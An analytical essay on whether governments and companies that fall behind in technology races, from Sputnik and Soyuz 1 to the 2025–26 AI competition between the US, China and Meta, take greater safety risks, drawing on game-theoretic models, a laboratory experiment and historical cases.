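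His choice then depends on whether he thinks he would suffer from an AI accident. The accident might harm people in another country, harm his own citizens without anyone tracing it to his decision, or happen years later under a successor. In each case he would give the harm little weight, much as the owner of an insolvent thrift ignored losses that the insurance fund would pay.

An unpopular leader close to an election has more reason to gamble. If he has only an even chance of keeping office whatever he does, S is 7, and success could gain him 3 points instead of 0.6. As long as a failed programme wouldn't make his position worse, his break-even probability is again zero, and only a stronger scruple would hold him back. But he would need results before the vote, which favours an early release or a public demonstration over slow research.

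Trump's case is different because the American constitution bars him from being elected president again. If he retires safely at the end of his term whatever happens in AI, then success, caution and failure are all worth 4 to him. The top and bottom of the fraction are both zero, so the formula gives no answer. Keeping office gives him no reason to gamble or to refrain, so he would need another motive to accelerate desperately, such as pride, conviction or loyalty to the candidates who run after his term.

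## Taking more risk because one is behind

When a prize goes only to the winner, gambling can be worthwhile for leaders who are behind, even if their jobs are safe. A president who will retire safely whatever happens in AI may still badly want his country to win. An official may want the same because he thinks the first country to build very capable AI will dominate the others, and a founder may want his company to win so that it makes history.

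### A prize for first place

Suppose two laboratories are competing for a contract that goes to whichever has the higher test score at the end of the year. One is 6 points ahead. A careful programme adds 10 points for certain. A rushed programme has a 20 per cent chance of adding 20 points and an 80 per cent chance of adding only 4, so it adds 7.2 points on average.

If both laboratories are careful, the laggard loses by 6 points. If the laggard rushes, it has a one-in-five chance of winning by 4 and otherwise loses by 12. Rushing will probably leave it with a worse model, but it still has a reason to rush because losing by 12 points is no worse for it than losing by 6. Second place limits its losses, much as limited liability did for the owner of an insolvent thrift.

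The same laboratory would be careful if it were level with its rival, because a tie would give it an even chance of the contract, while rushing against a careful rival would give it only a 20 per cent chance. It takes the risk only because it is behind, which makes this a case of desperate acceleration.

Small changes to the example remove the incentive to rush. If the gap is 12 points, even a successful rush leaves the laggard 2 points short. If customers pay each laboratory according to the quality of its model, a guaranteed 10 points is better than an average of 7.2. And if a failed rush would bankrupt the laggard, losing by 12 points is much worse than losing by 6.

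The laggard's gamble may also lead the leader to rush. If both are careful, the leader is certain to win. If only the laggard rushes, the leader's chance of winning falls to 80 per cent. If the leader rushes too, its chance rises to 84 per cent, because it then loses only when the laggard is lucky and the leader isn't.

People in experiments often take more risk when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews studies of tournaments in which participants took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when more of the prize went to the winner. The results also varied with the rules and with participants' earlier wins and losses. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied professional weightlifters, who have to announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it, and found that those ranked just behind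 the leaders took the most risk, while those much further down took less.

### Why a distant laggard may give up

The weightlifters far down the ranking resemble the losing firms in economists' models of patent races. In these models, firms spend money on research, and the first to make a discovery gets the patent. The firms mainly choose how hard to work, and a firm that gives up saves the money it would have spent.

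Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 how a small lead can end such a race. Suppose both firms can see each other's progress, and the follower has to draw level before it can go ahead. The follower knows that the leader will work harder whenever the gap narrows, so it drops out at once rather than spend money on a race it can't win. The leader can then take its time. The follower stays in if it can leapfrog, for instance by making a discovery that carries it past the leader, or by making progress that the leader notices too late.

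In 1987 Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races in which luck affects how quickly research succeeds, so a follower always has some chance. They found that the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

Extra effort changes the result most when the race is close. Suppose one more unit of effort raises a level firm's chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent. On the S-shaped curve that economists often use to model contests, the same unit raises the chance of a firm three units behind from 5 to 12 per cent. If the prize is worth $100 million, the extra effort is worth $23 million to the level firm and $7 million to the firm that is behind. If it costs $10 million, only the level firm gains by making it.

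Patent races and the contract example lead to different conclusions because a firm that falls behind in a patent race can save money by giving up, while the laboratory in the contract example spends the same amount either way and chooses only how to spend it. A real laggard could both cut its budget and put what remains into long shots.

| Condition | The laggard takes more risk if | The laggard holds back or gives up if |
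|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | One lucky success could close it | Even its best result would leave it behind |
| Value of second place | It is low, however close the result | It is substantial, and rises with the quality of the model |
| Cost of trying | It is small or already paid | It is large, and stopping saves it |
| Cost of failure | Others bear it | The laggard bears it too |
| Leader's response | The leader notices too late | The leader sees the laggard coming and speeds up |

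An AI race between countries meets some of the conditions for gambling. A breakthrough could close a gap of about half a year, and each side can hide models it hasn't released. But second place is worth a lot, because a country with the second-best models can use them in its factories, hospitals and army, and its companies can sell access to them. It therefore has little reason to give up or to stake everything on a small chance of leading.

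This changes if the country's leader believes that first place will settle everything. He may then gamble while his own job is perfectly safe.

### What models of AI races predict

Models of AI races include a risk of disaster that grows when competitors hurry. They differ on whether the race is more dangerous when one competitor lags behind or when rivals are close.

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its chosen safety level, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − e, where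 e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

Suppose both teams know how capable the other is. If the leader's safety level is s, losing is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard. Winning is worth the laggard's own safety level, so the laggard won't lower its safety below (1 − e)s to win. The leader knows this and chooses the highest safety level at which the laggard still can't win. That level is the capability gap divided by e, capped at 1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same result as a special case of its model.

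With e at 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard 0.1. With a gap of 0.8, they choose 1 and 0.2. With no gap, both choose 0 and disaster is certain. The laggard is never more careful than the leader, but because it loses the race, it does harm only by forcing the leader to lower its safety level. It also becomes more careful, not more desperate, as it falls further behind.

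Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so the weaker state sometimes wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. A state half a point ahead has a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99 per cent chance when it is 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to change the result.

How much risk a state takes also depends on what it knows about its rivals' capabilities. When capabilities are public, a state that is far behind can see that cutting corners on safety won't help, though it might if the race were close. When each state knows only its own capability, weaker states choose less safety because they can't tell whether their rival is far ahead or just as weak. By this reasoning, a state that is far behind is more dangerous if it doesn't know how far behind it is.

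In another version of the model, the losing state's tests can also cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because the loser is usually less careful and partly because each state gains less from its own caution. This version probably fits AI better, since a badly safeguarded AI system could do harm even if a rival had a better one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. If the rivals are moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, the laggard cuts corners on safety. In that case the danger falls when the laggard catches up, so an even race can be safer than an unequal one.

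A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why both hostility and capability matter. Let victory be worth 0, defeat −e and disaster −1. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Deploying is the better choice if

e > d / (w + d)

If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and the chance of winning is 30 per cent, the laggard gambles if it thinks defeat is more than a quarter as bad as disaster. If its chance of winning falls to 2 per cent, it gambles only if it thinks defeat is more than five-sixths as bad as disaster.

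*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Under the formula, an official with a 30 per cent chance of winning would accept up to a 30 per cent chance of disaster if he thought defeat was half as bad as disaster. He wouldn't need to fear for his job to accept that risk. But disaster here means a catastrophe for both countries, and it is hard to believe that coming second would be half as bad if his country could later narrow the gap.

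The same reasoning suggests that making second place better would reduce this risk-taking. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact works only in some circumstances, and rivals would have to trust each other to keep to it.

Other models explain why developers race even when none of them is behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more developers, a larger share of it goes to speed. In their model, each developer chooses only once, so none can fall behind partway through and become desperate.

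In Gan's own model, three equal laboratories take 18 months to get through a period of rapid progress that would last 69 months if they followed a common rule. In Gan's main scenario, the contest for first place accounts for most of the difference. But Gan set the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race this fast, so the result shows only how much they would have to care about winning to do so.

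*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If this danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, the leader may pause to let the follower catch up, and both then move no faster than safety research allows. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

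In this model, the follower races at full speed until it draws level, even when the leader holds back. It has reason to hurry because the longer it takes to catch up, the less willing the leader is to wait. Racing adds no danger while the follower is behind, since the danger depends only on the most capable system. That would change if a weaker system could also cause a disaster.

The leader's expectations matter more. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival would then keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. A laggard that could credibly promise to stop after catching up might make the leader more cautious.

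### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race by having them play a game for money. In July 2026 they reported results for 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played the role of a company developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

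Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had taken the most steps received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

Choosing Unsafe also created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, and one who did so in half the rounds faced half of it. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

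Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also predicted that players' choices in the race would be related to their attitudes to risk, as measured by a choice among six coin-toss gambles. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time.

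The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent maximum and 43 per cent of the group with a 90 per cent maximum. The difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

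They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were more than 80 per cent higher if their rival had chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. In the main estimate, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step behind instead of level raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, for example from a 50 to a 57 per cent chance (the coefficient is −0.296 for each step ahead). If position made no difference, an estimate this large would appear about one time in twenty (p = 0.048). When the analysis leaves out what players chose in the first round, the coefficient is −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113).

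The effect shrinks or reverses after other combinations of choices. The table shows the sum of the published coefficients for each case. A negative sum means that players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead, and a positive sum means the opposite.

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
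| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 |

For example, the effect for a player who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival is −0.296 + 0.466, or +0.170. Simpler analyses that estimate one effect for all situations also give small positive estimates, 0.106 and 0.065. On average, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

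These averages could hide a real effect. Players who like taking risks choose Unsafe, get ahead as a result and choose it again, which makes being ahead look like a cause of recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their findings on race position are exploratory and don't establish causation. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would be a much better test.

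The rules also gave losing players an unusually strong reason to be reckless, because setbacks applied only to players who won or tied. A player who was going to lose earned 1.4 points more in each round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival did, without risking a setback. For the winner of a nine-round race in the 90 per cent group, each Unsafe choice added 10 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 points. Given this difference, it is surprising that players who were behind didn't respond more strongly. Perhaps they couldn't tell that they were going to lose, since the race could end at any time after the fifth round.

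This design follows an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which the risk also falls only on developers who ignore safety. It fits a company that wins a market with a rushed product and then collapses when the product fails, but not a disaster that harms everyone, because then a developer that rushed to catch up could be harmed by its own haste even if it lost the race. The experiment is slight evidence that people take more risks when they are behind, and very little evidence of how heads of government would act when facing a catastrophe.

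### Whether less caution buys speed

Choosing Unsafe made players in the experiment 50 per cent faster. A real developer that is behind may gain far less, because building a better model takes a lot of computing power, and being careless doesn't get it more chips.

In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. It takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each extra percentage point of computing power for capability research shortens this period by about 0.11 months.

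If the laboratory moved all its safety computing into capability research, it would save about 16 days, or 3 per cent of the total. It would save much more time, nearly three and a half months by Gan's formula, if it kept its safety research and stopped serving customers instead.

A shortage of chips makes a bigger difference than either. Suppose a laggard has a sixteenth of the laboratory's computing power, which is roughly the ratio 80,000 Hours gives for China relative to the United States. By the same formula, it would need about 37 months instead of 18, and abandoning safety research would save it only about three weeks.

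These figures extend a scenario whose numbers Gan assumed. They leave out distillation and computing power rented abroad, which help explain why Chinese developers are about half a year behind rather than 19 months. If distillation saves a laggard even a few months, it helps far more than giving up safety research, and it doesn't require the laggard to be less careful with its own models.

The figures could also understate what a developer that is behind would gain by neglecting safety, because safety work takes time as well as computing power. If AI systems do most of the research and people have to check their work, the checking may become the slowest step. A developer that stopped checking could then move much faster with the same chips, but it would be less likely to notice if its systems were doing something dangerous. Gan's model doesn't include the choice to stop checking, and how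 much that choice matters depends on how much of a developer's time human review takes.

Carelessness saves the most time in deployment. Military approval takes so long in the United States that a country six months behind could give its soldiers better models than American soldiers have just by skipping its own checks. It wouldn't need any more chips, but its soldiers would be relying on systems that nobody had properly tested.

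## What leaders and companies did on falling behind, from Sputnik to 2026

Governments and companies have fallen behind in technology many times, and historians know how some of their leaders responded. Four facts matter in each case: who was behind, what the leader personally stood to lose, whether the leader accepted dangers they had refused before, and what happened to them afterwards.

The table leaves out money, because spending more isn't desperate acceleration unless the leader also accepts more danger.

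| Leader and contest | Position | What he stood to lose | Did he accept more danger? | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower, satellites, 1957 | Behind | Prestige | No | Retired at the end of his term |
| Mao, industrial output, 1958 | Far behind | Prestige | Yes, for other people | Kept power until he died |
| Kennedy, Moon decision, 1961 | Behind | Prestige, perhaps re-election | Little at the time | An assassin killed him in 1963 |
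| Brezhnev, Soyuz 1, 1967 | Behind | Prestige | Yes, for a cosmonaut | Kept power until he died |
| Johnson, Apollo 8, 1968 | Ahead | Prestige | Yes, for three astronauts | Retired as he had planned |
| Trump, AI, 2025–26 | Ahead | Prestige, his party's seats | Resisted some safeguards, later backed others | In office, but his party lost Congress |
| Xi, AI, 2022–26 | Behind | Prestige, growth | No clear sign | In office |
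| Zuckerberg, AI, 2025–26 | Behind, then close to level | Prestige, money | No clear sign | Still runs Meta |
| Altman and Amodei, AI, 2026 | At or near the front | Customers, investors | Less, for short periods | Still run their companies |

These cases can't show how often laggards take desperate risks, because they are well known partly for their drama, and laggards who quietly give up attract less attention. In 1971, for example, Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, although Soviet and Anglo-French ones were already flying. Richard Nixon, who had supported the project, won re-election by a landslide the next year. Britain also cancelled its satellite launcher in 1971, three months before the rocket put its first and only satellite into orbit. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of leaders who fell behind, compiled without regard to what they did next,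 and no such list seems to exist.

### Eisenhower's calm after Sputnik

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Senator Stuart Symington, a possible Democratic candidate for president, demanded a special session of Congress. According to American Heritage, President Dwight Eisenhower refused, and declined to speak on television for fear of seeming alarmed. His press conference five days after the launch was one of the most hostile of his presidency.

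Eisenhower said Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", TIME's *The Race to Come* reported. He ordered an urgent review of the missile programme but planned no crash programme in the meantime. Over the following year he set up NASA and funded more science teaching. He rejected the most expensive proposal in a secret report on the Soviet threat, a nationwide system of fallout shelters.

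Eisenhower had reasons to be calm. He had won re-election the year before, and the constitution barred him from a third term. Declassified records show that he had also expected Sputnik and even welcomed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal*. He wanted other governments to accept that satellites could pass over any country without permission, and a Soviet satellite crossing the United States helped to set that precedent. A history published by NASA also says the administration saw Sputnik less as a military threat than as a help to this plan. But Eisenhower hadn't expected Americans to conclude that their country was behind in rockets.

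This makes Eisenhower a poor test of how leaders behave when they think they are losing. *Eisenhower's Parallel Track* (Shanahan, 2014) goes further and argues that his space policy wasn't a reaction to Sputnik. Eisenhower also didn't think the country had to win every contest. According to History News Network, he advised Americans to choose areas where they could compete and win, since they couldn't beat the Soviets in everything.

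Eisenhower's restraint may have hurt his party's next candidate, Vice-President Nixon, more than it hurt him. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist, and narrowly beat Nixon.

### The Great Leap Forward

In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in steel production within about 15 years. The next year he launched the Great Leap Forward and set out to double steel output in a single year, from 5.35 to 10.7 million tonnes. Peasants melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces. Officials merged farms into huge communes and reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took its share of grain based on those reports. Estimates of deaths in the resulting famine range from about 15 million to 45 million.

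China was far behind, and Mao wanted economic standing, but he wouldn't have lost his position by being cautious. In 1956 his colleagues cut back a rush of investment, and he remained in charge. By 1958 he had rebuked the premier, Zhou Enlai, and others for that caution, and they no longer dared to oppose him. So Mao's willingness to take risks may have changed less than his colleagues' ability to stop him.

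At first Mao may also have believed the false harvest figures, in which case he was making a mistake rather than a gamble. That explanation is weaker after July 1959, when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter. Mao dismissed Peng and renewed the campaign, and the worst year of the famine followed.

A famine in the countryside couldn't remove Mao from power, so failure would leave him almost as well off as caution. By the break-even formula, even a small chance of success therefore made the risk worthwhile for him. He stayed party chairman until his death in 1976, while Peng and Liu Shaoqi, the head of state who had blamed the disaster mainly on human error, both died in custody. Mao was reckless, but he wasn't gambling for resurrection, because holding back would not have ruined him.

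### Kennedy picks a longer race

The United States could have sent the first person into space, but NASA lost first place by adding a test flight. In January 1961 it launched a chimpanzee on a rocket that flew too high and too far. Alan Shepard was to make the next flight, but the rocket's designers insisted on another test without a crew, which succeeded on 24 March. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April, and Shepard made his much shorter flight 23 days later.

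Kennedy suffered a second humiliation within days, when Cuban exiles backed by his government landed at the Bay of Pigs and lost. On 20 April he asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a dramatic space project that the United States could win. Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket designer, advised that the Soviets might well reach most of the nearer goals first because they already had large rockets. But a Moon landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful, which neither country had. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade.

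Kennedy chose a goal so distant that the Soviet lead hardly mattered. Apollo was expensive, eventually costing about $25 billion, but its odds of success weren't poor. Von Braun thought the United States had an excellent chance of landing on the Moon first, and the long deadline left time for tests.

Kennedy had won office by a small margin and may have worried about the 1964 election. But even if he had served two full terms, he would have left office almost a year before the deadline, so the landing was unlikely to save his presidency. In September 1963 he proposed to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, which a leader who needed an outright victory would have been unlikely to do. He was killed two months later, so nobody can tell whether voters would have punished him for losing.

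### Soyuz 1

By early 1967 the Soviet Union had fallen behind in crewed spaceflight. It had sent nobody into orbit for two years, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions and practised docking. Soviet planners hoped to recover with an ambitious first mission for their new Soyuz ship. They would launch two on successive days and dock them, and two cosmonauts would spacewalk from one to the other.

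In The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, the historian Asif Siddiqi describes how all three uncrewed Soyuz tests failed. In November 1966, one ship pointed the wrong way on its return and was lost. In December, an explosion wrecked the launch pad. The third ship came down in February 1967 with a hole in its heat shield, and searchers recovered it from the bottom of a lake. Another test was the natural next step, but on 23 April the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1. The ship developed faults in orbit, controllers called off the second launch, and Komarov died the next day when his parachute failed.

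Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme, had pressed for the flight, but most of the designers and engineers also recommended it. Ivan Prudnikov, one of the senior dissenters, objected that the new heat shield needed more testing. Vasily Mishin, the chief designer, complained in 1990 that bewildered officials had shouted at engineers to hurry, but denied that their deadlines had caused mistakes. Siddiqi doubts that the people who approved the flight were fully confident in the ship. He attributes the decision mainly to the American lead, but also to pressure to mark anniversaries and a management culture that discouraged dissent.

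Of the historical cases, this one comes closest to desperate acceleration. But the Soviet programme had also taken great risks while it was ahead. Mishin's predecessor, Sergei Korolev, had sent up the first spacewalker in 1965 without a fully successful test flight beforehand, though Siddiqi points out that Soyuz was much more complex than the earlier ships. Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* describes constant Kremlin pressure for spectacular missions, with May Day 1967 an attractive occasion for one. Leaders want a success for a holiday whether they are ahead or behind. The American lead probably increased an existing appetite for risk.

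The gamble also failed to save time, because the Soviet Union flew no more cosmonauts for 18 months. The United States won the Moon race in 1969, but nothing happened to the men who had pressed for haste. Brezhnev led the country until his death in 1982, and Ustinov became defence minister. Mishin lost his job in 1974, after the Soviet Moon rocket had failed four times. The government denied for two decades that it had tried to land anyone on the Moon, an option few leaders have after losing a war.

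### Apollo 8 and the cosmonauts who stayed home

The Americans also took a large risk, although they were ahead by 1968. A fire had killed three astronauts during a ground rehearsal in January 1967, and NASA had spent more than a year redesigning the Apollo capsule. In August 1968 George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme, proposed sending the Apollo 8 crew around the Moon in December. The lunar lander was behind schedule, so the crew couldn't test it in Earth orbit as planned. Intelligence reports also suggested that the Soviets might send cosmonauts around the Moon by the end of the year.

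Before Apollo 8, the Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, both times without a crew. On the second flight it shook violently, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. Apollo 8 also flew without a lander, so the crew had no backup engine to bring them home if the main one failed, a risk NASA had not originally planned to accept. Frank Borman and his two crewmates reached the Moon on Christmas Eve and returned safely.

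NASA had done more than the Soyuz managers to make success likely. Engineers had traced the rocket's faults and tested repairs on the ground, and senior officials waited for Apollo 7 to succeed in October before giving final approval. Still, they would probably have taken this step more slowly if the lander had been ready and the Soviets hadn't seemed close.

In December 1968 Soviet planners were behind, but they were more careful than the Americans and refused a gamble that might have restored their lead. In September they had sent an uncrewed Zond ship around the Moon and recovered it, but in November the next one lost its cabin air and crashed. They could have tried a crewed flight in early December, ahead of Apollo 8, but they kept the cosmonauts at home, perhaps because Komarov's death had taught them caution.

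Johnson, now president, can't have been trying to stay in office, because he had announced in March that he wouldn't run again. NASA took the risk because it had a deadline to meet, its lunar lander was late, and it feared losing its lead.

### Washington after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

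Trump's government did loosen controls, but mostly for reasons that predated R1. On his first day in office he revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His party had promised this in its 2024 platform, so DeepSeek can't have caused it. The shock may have made the policy easier to defend.

Trump has since resisted safeguards by appealing to America's lead. An order due on 21 May 2026 would have let developers submit advanced models for federal review before release. Trump postponed it, saying that the country was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way (Ferguson, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. In September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario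 Amodei, called for slower development, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Accepting danger for fear of falling behind is different from accepting it after having fallen behind.

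The fear of falling behind can persist after evidence shows that the rival is not ahead. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany was ahead. By late 1944, American investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued at full speed. Axios points out that Germany surrendered well before the United States had used or revealed the weapon.

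But the administration hasn't always acted as though second place would be a catastrophe. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which are fast enough to train and run advanced models, to approved customers in China. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Although none of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China, a president desperate to stay ahead would not have approved the sales.

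In the autumn Washington turned to measures that protect a lead without accepting more danger. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through data centres abroad. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. Such promises are easy to break, but they are a step towards caution.

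Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues don't say which way those voters leaned, but in a poll Ferguson cites, 76 per cent of Americans wanted AI regulated, including almost 80 per cent of Trump voters. The United States was ahead of China, so if the president's party lost seats over AI, being behind was not the reason.

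### Beijing and the chip controls

Chinese companies have had to compete with restricted access to the best American chips since October 2022, and they have responded partly by getting around the limits and partly by working within them. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases for lack of hardware. Delay is an ordinary response to a shortage, whereas a desperate developer would more likely have released an unfinished model on time.

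Chinese companies also compete on other measures. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this both to the constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites the industry analyst Xiang Ligang, who says the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for quite some time. He thinks China can match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. The appearance of this forecast in a state newspaper suggests that China's leadership doesn't see the gap as a humiliation it has to hide.

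Chinese developers seem to have been less careful than American ones. Anthropic, which competes with them, says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. This is evidence of weak safeguards, but to show desperation, someone would have to find that the same developers had been more careful when they were closer to the front, or became less careful as the gap grew.

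Chinese AI firms appear to have become more careful in 2026, while they were falling further behind. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model, the internal settings users need to run and alter it themselves.

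Chinese officials were also working on wider risks. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a test of model safety. Samm Sacks's article on what the West misunderstands about AI safety in China, *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, describes a September report linked to the country's internet regulator. The report calls for evaluation before deployment and discusses a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. Sacks adds that some companies withdrew their AI agents from app stores to be sure of complying with a new rule on companion chatbots, giving up customers while China was behind.

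This restraint has other explanations. Charles Li, an analyst whom Ding and Anderson quote, thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber abilities as strategic assets, and an export ban would keep them at home without making them safer. The Party also fears AI as a threat to its control. Limits on what the public can use are weak evidence of what the army has.

Chinese experts haven't embraced a general slowdown either. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he also wanted limits on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Gao is an adviser, not a member of the government. His view is also much like Washington's, so it isn't unique to the country that is behind.

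### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and many developers found them disappointing. Critics noticed that the version near the top of a popular ranking was not the one Meta had released to the public. Mark Zuckerberg stood to lose money and standing, but like a personalist ruler he did not stand to lose his job, because his special shares give him most of the votes in the company.

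Mark Zuckerberg responded mainly by spending. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Meta's capital spending may reach $145 billion in 2026. According to finanzen.at's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta Platforms Is Pouring Up to $145 Billion Into AI* (2026), this spending has pushed free cash flow below zero and led Meta to stop buying back its shares. If the investment fails, shareholders will bear most of the loss.

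The money didn't bring quick success. In July 2026, the Hong Kong outlet now財經 reported in *朱克伯格:過去四個月 AI智能體開發並未如預期般加速* that Wang's first model, released in April, had fared poorly. Zuckerberg told staff that senior managers had worried at the start of the year that Meta was moving too slowly. If being behind made him reckless, he had the most reason to cut tests during these months.

Meta says it did the opposite. Wang said in November that he and Zuckerberg had delayed the Muse model by several months over safety, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026). Wang was responding to critics who thought his warnings about AI conflicted with his job, so he had a reason to stress the delay. Companies also postpone models that don't work well enough. Still, Meta accepted a public delay while it was trying to catch up.

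In September the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had cited Meta's own delay. The delay is compatible with that view if he thinks each company can judge its own models. Both also suit a company that is catching up, since a common limit on speed might keep it behind. Forlini (2026) writes in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's models had reached the frontier by October, calls Zuckerberg an accelerationist, and thinks Meta's progress has ended hopes of an agreed pace.

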